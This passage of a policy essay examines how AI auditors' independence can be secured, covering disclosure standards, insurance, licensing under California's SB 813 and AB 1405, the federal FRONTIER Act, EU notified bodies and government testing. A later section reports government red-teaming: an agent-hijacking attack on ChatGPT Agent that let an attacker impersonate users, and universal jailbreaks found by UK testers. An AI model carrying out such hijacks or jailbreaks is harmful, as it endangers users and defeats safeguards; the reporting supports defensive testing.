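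After the article appeared, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. His response, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that the standard has large gaps. The checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so an evaluator who left the company last month or is negotiating for a job there can still answer "no". Scientific journals commonly cover a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before submission.

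In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job, but the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. His source is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR apparently disclosed more than the checklist required. In another case, he writes, someone who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not list the earlier job.

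AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so, which is another gap. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works on OpenAI's training runs. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the work. Bak-Coleman notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor's money could create a less familiar conflict of interest by making an evaluator too harsh.

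AEF-1 could easily close the employment gap by requiring evaluators to disclose their employment over the past four years and any job talks, and by barring people in active talks from working on the evaluation. Barring everyone who recently worked at a developer would be much more disruptive, because the field has few experts and former employees often know best where to look. Disclosure is probably enough for most former employees.

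Dependence on future access is a harder problem because AEF-1 can't fix it. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who worries that, after a critical report, they won't be offered a job or invited back. Disclosing that worry doesn't remove it, and every evaluator who needs a developer's permission shares it. To remove it, someone other than the developer would have to decide who gets access. The Forum does not appear to have published a reply to either article.

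### Taking the choice away from the developer

A public body could choose the auditor and order the developer to admit it. This would address the problems of fees and future access together, and it is the closest equivalent to the random assignment used in Gujarat. The best objection is that the public body may also want a lenient auditor. A government that sees its AI companies as national champions could appoint firms that rarely find problems, and auditors would then try to please the government. Drawing names at random from an approved list would limit this risk for routine audits, which several firms can do. For rare specialities, the public body would have to pick someone and publish its reasons.

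Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together its founding members to provide the first money. The proposal describes philanthropy as too unpredictable and small to support the field. A common fund would give evaluators steadier income and make them less dependent on any one company.

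But the Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own association, so the companies being audited would at first fund the audits jointly, and they might all prefer lenient auditors. A compulsory levy, with trustees from outside the industry, would be safer because no company could threaten to stop paying. Even then, the second row of the earlier table applies if each developer still chooses its own auditor.

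### Rotation and re-checks

Rotating auditors limits how much future work one client can offer them. It also brings in a new auditor who may notice what the last one overlooked or hid. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation for auditors of company accounts during the reforms of 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

The objection to rotating auditors is that each new one has to learn the client's systems. METR's team needed about eleven weeks at Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up research, and a replacement would spend much of that time getting started. There are also so few evaluators that a developer would soon be back to the first one. The three-year limit in Gujarat didn't stop false reports, presumably because an auditor who lost one plant could use a reputation for leniency to win another. Rotating individual staff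 within an evaluator would preserve more knowledge, but the evaluator would still want to be invited back.

Re-checks look more promising, because they make leniency riskier for auditors no matter who pays them. They work less well when honest results vary. Suppose two honest testers each send Larch a fresh random sample of 500 cyberattack requests, and its true rate of useful help is 2.4%. Their counts of useful answers will differ by nine or fewer about 95% of the time, so a tester who found 18 and reported 12 would be hard to catch. Honest counts would differ less if both testers sent the same requests to the same saved version of Larch, so auditors should keep the requests and that version.

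Repeating a test also won't reveal whether the first auditor chose easy questions or softened the conclusion. The second tester must be free to try new questions, and it needs the same access as the first, which doubles the developer's exposure to leaks. It must also be independent, as in Gujarat, where the colleges that did the re-checks never audited the trial's plants for their owners.

### Letting an insurer hire the inspector

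*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, criticises plans in which governments license private verifiers but developers select and pay them. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that an insurer that underestimates the risk could lose its own money.

An insurer that underestimates the danger of Larch loses money when Larch hurts someone, even if nobody proves the insurer was careless, whereas a certifier loses only if someone exposes its mistake. The institute, also known as LawAI, adds that an insurer wants to reduce risks so that it can attract more customers with cheaper premiums. Once it has sold a policy, it also gains directly from any further reduction in risk. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices to monitor driving.

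Calder would still choose its insurer, so insurers could compete by asking fewer questions. The insurer with the lowest standards would attract the riskiest clients, and their claims should discourage it if they arrive soon enough. If serious claims are rare, it could collect premiums for years before learning that its prices were too low.

Insurers also mostly lack the information they need. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* observes that they can't see which models their customers run, or whether customers really have the safety controls they claim. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still never developed a way to verify customers' security. CSIS is writing mainly about businesses that use AI. A law could give the insurers of a few frontier developers much better access, but they would still need people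 who could understand what they saw. One commentator in Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* expects mandatory audits to make clearer insurance cover possible. On this view, insurance depends on audits, though the insurer could hire the auditor.

Supporters of insurance can also have conflicts of interest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives a contact address at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but states that the company did not fund the research.

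### Pricing a catastrophe

The strongest objection to relying on insurance is that insurers can't reliably price the worst accidents. Car insurers calculate premiums from millions of past crashes, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes. Suppose Larch could cause $100 billion of damage, and experts put the chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 each year. The expected loss is then between $100 million and $1 billion a year, which is too wide a range for setting a useful premium.

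The limit on the policy matters even more than the uncertainty. If the insurer covers only the first $1 billion, its expected loss from this disaster is between $1 million and $10 million a year, or 1% of the total. It has a good reason to prevent a $500 million accident, but it loses nothing more once the damage passes $1 billion. Calder has the same problem, because it can't pay more than it owns.

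Catastrophe bonds could raise the limit. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it as collateral while the developer pays them something like an insurance premium. If a catastrophe meets conditions set in advance by the bond, the investors lose money, which goes towards paying for the damage. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover for a licence. But investors who each hold a small share of many bonds have little reason to inspect Calder, and they have no better data on past disasters than insurers do.

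The government could also insure against AI disasters itself. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme that would charge developers according to their risk. Officials could raise Calder's fee if it ignored a warning. But they would have to estimate the same unknown probabilities as a private insurer, and Calder would lobby for a low fee. Trout accepts that even a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills or permanently disempowers humanity.

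Compulsory insurance is therefore most useful for incidents large enough to worry an insurer but small enough for it to cover, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital for a week. For a disaster that nobody could pay for, the threat of financial loss will not make an inspector careful enough, so there is a much stronger case for having a public body appoint the auditor and re-check the work.

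## Laws that license or register private AI auditors

A government can let private firms audit AI while deciding which firms may do so and withdrawing approval from those that do it badly. California passed two laws for this purpose in September 2026. A bill in Congress would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire federally licensed auditors. The California laws and the bill both use the term "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) for the auditors they designate or license.

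### Regulatory markets and private governance

Much of the theory behind IVOs comes from Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislators and officials know too little about AI to turn the public's wishes into good technical rules, and that companies that regulate themselves don't have to follow those wishes.

Under their proposal, the government chooses the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that seem able to achieve it. Every company in the industry must buy the services of one of these regulators, but can choose which. The regulators work out their own methods and compete for clients. The government measures the results and revokes the licence of any regulator whose clients do too much harm.

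Suppose the government wants to limit the number of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals. One private regulator might make a developer test its model every week and strengthen the model's filters. Another might leave the filters alone and watch customers' accounts for signs of an attack. If the second method prevents as many attacks at half the price, developers will switch to the second regulator, and officials don't have to know in advance which method works better. This is an advantage when the technology changes faster than anyone can rewrite the rules.

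*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system that is voluntary for developers. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

The reward might attract developers that would fight a compulsory scheme, but it can weaken the legal claims of people harmed by their systems. If a criminal used Larch to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might have no claim against Calder because Calder held a certificate. Hadfield and Clark's version avoids this problem because companies have to take part.

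### Whether auditors would compete on leniency

Competition could also favour the most lenient private regulator. Polluting plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors and got reports that understated their pollution, and AI developers have the same reason to prefer a lenient regulator.

Supporters of licensing can reply that an auditor that hides a fault to please one client risks losing its licence, and with it every other client. The government can also refuse a licence to anyone whose methods are too weak, so auditors compete above a minimum standard. In Ball's scheme, a developer's legal protection depends on its certifier, so the developer has some reason to avoid one that the government may soon close.

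All these replies depend on the government noticing that an auditor is lax, which is difficult when the harm is rare. Suppose a developer with a careful private regulator has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a developer with a lax one has a 3% chance. Each regulator has two clients. The chances of getting through ten years without a catastrophe are:

Careful regulator: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

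Lax regulator: 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

The lax regulator would probably go ten years without an incident. The careful regulator would be only about 1.5 times as likely to do the same, so the government would learn very little from that record. The difference would show up much sooner for something like minor collisions between self-driving cars, where there are thousands of cases to count.

Regulatory markets therefore suit frequent, measurable harms better than catastrophes. For catastrophes, the government would have to study near misses or repeat some of the private regulator's tests. It would then need some of the expertise that it was using private regulators to supply.

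### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California's SB 813 was initially close to Ball's scheme, but lawmakers changed it, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In an early version, the state attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organisations would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certification from any that no longer met their requirements.

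Certifying a model would also have helped its developer if somebody sued over an injury or property damage. The court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. This protection was weaker than Ball's, because the person suing could still win.

Lawmakers later removed the presumption, replaced the organisations with IVOs and gave a new commission the job of choosing them. They then dropped the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. Some summaries still describe the older versions. The one at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) includes the commission, although the enacted text further down the page does not.

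Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. An auditor that wants the designation applies to the agency, describes its qualifications and proposes the benchmarks and methods it will use. The agency must consider whether the auditor has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses.

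An IVO may accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. Calder can therefore choose and pay its IVO, and the IVO still has an incentive to please Calder so that it gets hired again.

Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes to its governance or funding, but it does not have to report what it found at any developer. The state could read a designated IVO's reports for years without learning that Larch had failed.

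The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. They must take account of conflicts of interest, misleading applications or audit reports, poor records, failure to follow appropriate standards, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence or integrity. Including cybersecurity is sensible because an IVO that had tested Larch for hacking ability would hold results an attacker would want.

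### What the audit is worth in court

Under the enacted law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A law firm writes on Mondaq that the exact meaning is unclear, but it thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The audit could also hurt the developer in court. In the first section's example, Calder's testing firm recommended tightening a safeguard, and Calder released Larch without doing so. A hospital that sued Calder could use the recommendation to argue that Calder knew about the weakness. Calder's lawyers might then advise it to commission fewer or narrower audits. But a company that had followed an honest auditor's advice could use the audit as evidence that it had taken care.

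A voluntary scheme that avoids this problem entirely would be hard to design, but the old presumption of reasonable care had a worse one. Calder would have benefited from the presumption just by holding a certificate, even if the certifier had asked easy questions, until the hospital found enough evidence to rebut it.

### Registering auditors under AB 1405

Under the companion law, AB 1405, nobody in California may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to Mondaq. Registration mostly involves disclosure. The auditor lists its services, certifications and operating procedure, and the laws it audits against.

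The law's conduct rules are stricter. An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it can't evaluate its own earlier work. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If the agency confirms a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

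AB 1405 also has a 12-month cooling-off period. An auditor can't assign anyone who, during that time, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. This improves on AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, which has no such period, but it wouldn't exclude a former Calder employee who had worked on something else.

The definition of a covered audit may leave out much of the work that matters most for frontier AI. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Since 2026, one such law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. A check on whether Calder follows its published framework would probably count, but a test of whether Larch can break into a hospital's network might not. If it doesn't, an unregistered firm could still run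 the test.

The definition in an earlier version of SB 813 also included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. The enacted version at least lets an organisation become an IVO without doing legal compliance audits, so a specialist in testing dangerous capabilities could qualify.

### California's plan to make audits compulsory

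Nine days after signing the two laws, California Governor Newsom sped them up with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order moves the deadline for publishing the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027 and requires the agency to start the auditor register by 1 December 2027.

The order also told the agency to consult experts on whether developers should have to let IVOs into their offices for periodic audits, and whether IVOs should verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must already file. The experts also considered an emergency shutdown system, or "kill switch", and wider incident reporting. Some of these ideas were in SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and which Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

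Hadfield was one of the four outside experts, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations, which the state published in November, would replace the voluntary system with compulsory testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed IVOs would turn these into tests. IVOs would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would close the largest gap in SB 813's reporting rules.

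The recommendations would also let the state revoke the licence of an IVO that was no longer independent or competent enough, and they ask the state to consider assigning auditors itself. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

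State assignment would largely remove that pressure, but it departs sharply from regulatory markets. In Hadfield and Clark's theory, private regulators improve their methods because they compete for clients. IVOs that depended on the state for work would have less reason to find cheaper methods and more reason to please officials. State assignment is probably still the better choice for rare catastrophes, since the government can't easily tell whether competition has produced better audits or easier ones.

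The experts suggest funding CalCompute, a planned public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. This could work against their other recommendations. With a 10% surcharge, Calder would pay an extra $500,000 for a $5 million audit but only $100,000 for a $1 million audit, giving it another reason to want a shallow audit. A charge based on the company's revenue or computing power could raise the same money without making thorough audits more expensive.

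The legislature would have to pass all of this. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation.

### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a federal bill, H.R. 9925, in July 2026, and Representative Lori Trahan proposed a revision in November. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires two kinds of audit and sets different rules for the auditors who do each.

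The first is an annual compliance audit, which checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, over three years, have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor needs relevant experience but no licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on its findings.

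The second audit assesses whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the three years must hire a licensed IVO to carry it out and report at least every six months. The IVO also examines the risks from models that the company uses only internally, where many of the 2026 incidents began.

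Licensing only the second kind of auditor makes sense, because judging adequacy takes rarer skills and more discretion than checking compliance.

Suppose an IVO finds a weakness in Calder's safeguards. It sends its report simultaneously to Calder and to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Calder has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether those actions are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Calder must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted version of the report.

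Sending the report to Calder and the government at the same time is one of the bill's best features. Under some current arrangements, a developer can edit an evaluator's summary before anyone else reads it. Calder could still try to influence the IVO during the assessment, but it could not soften the finished report before the government saw it.

If the IVO believes that Larch poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, not the IVO, can then restrict the model. This keeps the coercive decision with the government, as the case law on private regulators requires.

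The rules on who can read compliance audits are less clear. One provision gives the Under Secretary the redacted report, and another gives the Under Secretary access to it on request. But a general provision on redactions requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Congress should clarify that the Under Secretary must receive the unredacted report.

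### A very open standard

The IVO must judge whether Calder achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose Larch brings benefits of $20 billion a year and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of the disaster is 1% a year, the expected loss is $10 billion and Larch passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and Larch fails. Nobody can estimate such probabilities accurately enough to tell 1% from 3%, so two honest IVOs could easily disagree.

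The standard also combines different people's benefits and losses. Calder and its customers might receive most of the $20 billion, while people who never used Larch suffer most of the damage. How much risk those people should have to bear is a political question. Hadfield and Clark wanted the government to answer such questions and leave the methods to private regulators, but the bill leaves much of the answer to whoever does the calculation.

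The Under Secretary has some control, because a licence applicant must submit its metrics and methods for approval. The regulations could set a maximum probability for particular kinds of disaster or specify how IVOs must treat uncertain estimates. Without such rules, a developer could seek out the IVO with the most optimistic assumptions and get a favourable answer even if that IVO is honest.

### How a federal IVO could lose its licence

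The bill's grounds for revoking a licence are tougher than California's. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the IVO's plan is materially misleading, if the IVO departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or if it loses its independence from the AI industry. New technology that makes its methods obsolete is also a ground.

SB 813 requires an auditor to be independent only from the company it assesses, so an auditor that receives money from Anthropic could still assess OpenAI. The federal test is stricter because it requires independence from the whole industry, and it might exclude that auditor. But every IVO would earn fees from AI developers, so the regulations would have to specify how much industry income an IVO can receive and still count as independent.

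An IVO can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards. This resembles the penalty for bad results in a regulatory market. The IVO can defend itself by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This defence may encourage IVOs to protect themselves by recommending a repair for every conceivable weakness. Readers of their reports could then miss the most important recommendations.

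The bill is much more lenient about lawsuits against IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from nearly all claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless IVO would owe no damages, and even one that lied would apparently owe none to a company that lost $2 billion worth of data if no one was hurt.

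There is a reasonable argument for some immunity, since a small non-profit couldn't pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse to do audits if a single mistake could bankrupt it. But the law could solve this by capping damages while still letting victims sue over gross negligence. If an IVO has full immunity for carelessness, losing its licence is almost the only penalty it faces, and officials may take years to discover that it is lax.

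The IVO's immunity does not cover the developer, so the hospital could still sue Calder even if the IVO's report was favourable. This is better for victims than Ball's exchange.

### What happens to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from imposing their own auditing, verification, transparency and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the July version targets laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

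Developers reasonably complain about conflicting state rules. If California and Illinois each required an audit with different criteria, Calder might pay twice for much the same work, and the scarce auditors would spend their time on duplicate reports. SB 813 addresses this by directing the agency to accept audits done for similar requirements where practicable.

The state audit duties could end before the federal ones are working. The Under Secretary has 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. The largest developers then have up to a year from the first suitable IVO licence to hire an IVO, and the IVO has up to six months to report. Even if the first licence came as soon as the rules were ready, the first report might not arrive until two years after enactment. It would be safer to keep each state's audit duty in force until the federal audit that replaces it has begun.

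### Notified bodies and self-assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends the system of notified bodies, which already check trains and medical devices, to some "high-risk" AI systems. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mostly by their purpose, such as sorting job applicants.

Most of these systems never go to a notified body. The act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and providers assess their own systems in seven of them, including critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border control. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the act and signs a declaration that the system complies.

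The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition. A provider can assess its own biometric system if it fully applies harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU has recognised) or equivalent specifications from the European Commission. If these don't exist or the provider doesn't fully follow them, it must use a notified body. The provider can normally choose which one, but a public authority acts as the notified body for systems meant for the police or for immigration and asylum authorities.

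AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows that product's existing assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body. Certificates last up to five years for AI in these products and up to four for the listed uses. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

Under the rule for biometrics, a provider may check itself if a settled standard exists. In rail, a notified body does the checking even when there are detailed specifications. In the seven areas other than biometrics, providers may assess themselves whether or not a standard exists. Self-assessment keeps costs down for the many small companies that make such software, but a biased hiring system might reach thousands of applicants before any outsider examined it.

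The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models such as Larch under separate rules in the act, so notified bodies would not audit Larch as a frontier model. If another company turned Larch into a tool for choosing job applicants, that company would be responsible for the high-risk assessment and could do it without a notified body.

The table compares the California laws, the July version of the FRONTIER Act and the EU's rules for notified bodies.

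| Question | SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | EU notified body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the audit? | The company's own choice | Size of the developer; repeated annually | Larger size; reports at least every six months | Some biometric systems and AI in some regulated products |
| What does the auditor check? | Controls needed to comply with state law; an IVO may also assess a model's risks | Whether the developer follows its framework | Whether the framework, governance and safeguards are adequate | Quality management and technical documentation, for biometrics |
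| Who qualifies? | Registered auditors from 2029; IVOs need a designation | A third party with relevant experience | A licensed IVO | A body designated by a member state |
| Who selects the auditor? | The company | The developer | The developer | Usually the provider |
| Who sees the report? | The client; the state receives no findings automatically | The government; the public sees a redacted version | The government and the developer together; the public sees a redacted version | The provider; authorities can demand documents |
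| What is it worth in court? | Relevant but not conclusive | No special protection | No special protection for the developer; near-total immunity for the IVO | It does not settle liability |
| How does the auditor lose its status? | Removal from the register, or loss of IVO designation | It has no licence to lose | Mandatory revocation on listed grounds | The authority restricts, suspends or withdraws its designation |

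### Requiring audits before there are auditors

California has written rules for auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028 but does not create a licensed profession to do them. Connecticut chose a pilot. This is a cheaper way to learn how many competent auditors would come forward, but a small trial can't show how they would behave once large fees were at stake.

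Auditing would require a manageable number of people. If six developers each needed a permanent team of 18, three times the size of METR's team at Anthropic, they would need 108 auditors in total. At $1 million a year each, which is Thomas's estimate for a good AI engineer, the auditors would cost $108 million a year. A developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's higher spending threshold would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI. Six such developers would spend about $20 billion, and the auditors would cost about 0.5% of that.

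The main obstacle is a shortage of qualified people, not money. Most people who could judge a training run work for developers or have recently left them, and independence rules exclude some of those willing to become auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum has only twelve members, and they have different specialities. An expert in biological weapons can't fill in for someone who knows how to detect scheming.

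A law that requires audits can increase demand for auditors faster than it increases the number of qualified ones. Without a licensing system, large accounting firms may do much of the auditing in Illinois. They know how to check internal controls and could do parts of a compliance audit well. AB 1405 already treats licensed accountants in good standing as meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements. But an accountant could confirm that Calder had run every test in its framework without noticing that the tests were too easy.

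A shortage of auditors also weakens the threat of revoking a licence. In 2005, US prosecutors settled a criminal case against the accounting firm KPMG over tax shelters. Arthur Andersen had collapsed three years earlier, and many people feared that losing KPMG would leave large companies with only three major auditors. Similarly, if two IVOs served all the frontier developers, the Under Secretary would leave half the industry without an auditor by revoking one licence, so the IVO might reasonably expect another chance.

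The FRONTIER Act partly avoids the mismatch by delaying the larger developers' duty until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client. However, a single IVO with room for one client is enough to start that year for all of them. It would be better to wait until several IVOs could together cover all the affected companies. The Act should also set a date after which government staff would do the assessments if there were still too few auditors, so that developers would not benefit from a shortage.

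Illinois could reduce its own problem by accepting auditors that California has designated as IVOs. But California is due to publish its criteria only eight months before 2028, which leaves little time for auditors to apply and the agency to examine them. Illinois could begin with the compliance checks that existing firms can do competently and add harder assessments as qualified auditors become available.

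## Government testing and approval of AI models

A government can test a new AI model and advise the developer, test it and keep a legal power to act on the result, or forbid its release until officials approve it. People often call all three "government testing", and the laboratory work may well be identical. The difference shows only when the result is bad, in what the government can do about it.

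Suppose government testers find that Calder's model Larch can break into hospital networks. If the government can only advise, it can warn Calder, but Calder can release Larch anyway. If the government has the power to restrict Larch, the model may already be on sale when officials decide whether to use that power. If the government must approve the release, Calder loses sales until officials decide.

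### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, was called the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports that CAISI reviews some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

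Government testing can work well. In 2025, staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, an attacker could take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

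UK AISI, which is part of the British government's science and technology department, also relies on developers' consent. Its staff look for ways around a model's safeguards, called jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests. UK AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The safeguards had improved a lot, but an expert could still get past them within a day.

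OpenAI had a strong incentive to fix a flaw that endangered its own customers. A developer is much less likely to follow advice that would cost it months of sales. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, Rep. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey accepts that good companies will cooperate with voluntary tests but doubts that every company will.

A government can put some pressure on developers without a new power to block models, because it is a large customer. In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed refusing government contracts to large developers whose models fail a security review. A developer would count as large if it spent at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or earned at least $500 million a year from AI. The proposal would put little pressure on a company that sells nothing to the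 government.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a second voluntary arrangement and gave the security agencies the main role in it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the arrangement covers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

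Calder can ask the government whether Larch is a "covered frontier model". If it is, Calder can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release Larch to "other trusted partners". Calder and the officials choose those partners together. For example, a power company might get early access so it can find and fix weaknesses in its own software before criminals have the same tool.

The 30 days are a maximum, so Calder could offer three days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The order states that nothing in that section of it authorises a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for new AI models.

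Keeping the tests secret stops developers from training their models on the questions, but it also means independent scientists can't check whether the questions are any good. The threshold is also based only on hacking ability, so if Larch were bad at hacking but gave excellent advice on making a pathogen, the order would not cover it.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can compel developers of general-purpose models to cooperate with an investigation, but it doesn't approve the models before their release. Its strongest powers under the EU's AI Act concern models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

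An investigation of Larch might start with an alert from the Commission's scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The Commission would first ask Calder for documents. If these were not enough to determine whether Calder was complying with the act, or if the Commission wanted to investigate a systemic risk, it could evaluate Larch itself. It could demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It could also appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

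If the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission could require Calder to reduce the risk. It could also require Calder to restrict Larch, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The act calls these orders "requests", but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses one, or that refuses access. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Calder could challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

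This gives Calder a much better reason to cooperate than CAISI can. But the Commission may be investigating a model that millions of people already use, and recalling a model does little once its developer has published the weights.

Some US legislators want to give the government a similar power to act, with less emphasis on evaluation. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would also have to build the technical means to obey. The department could act very quickly, but it would still need someone to tell it which models are dangerous.

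### How export controls took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government decided that a model already on the market threatened national security. It had no statute written for that situation, so it used export controls.

In the weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak.

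On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from other users at short notice, so it switched off both models for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter.

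*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) identifies the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic as an "is-informed" letter. The department uses such letters to tell one company that a particular export needs a licence, even if no published rule says so. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the department its general authority over commercial exports. Under the department's regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as exporting it to that person's country, so a rule about exports could affect Anthropic's foreign staff.

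The legal argument for stretching export controls this far is open to doubt. A customer who uses a hosted model never receives its weights, and the department had long advised that using software remotely is not in itself an export of it. But a court might never have settled the question, because the 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency.

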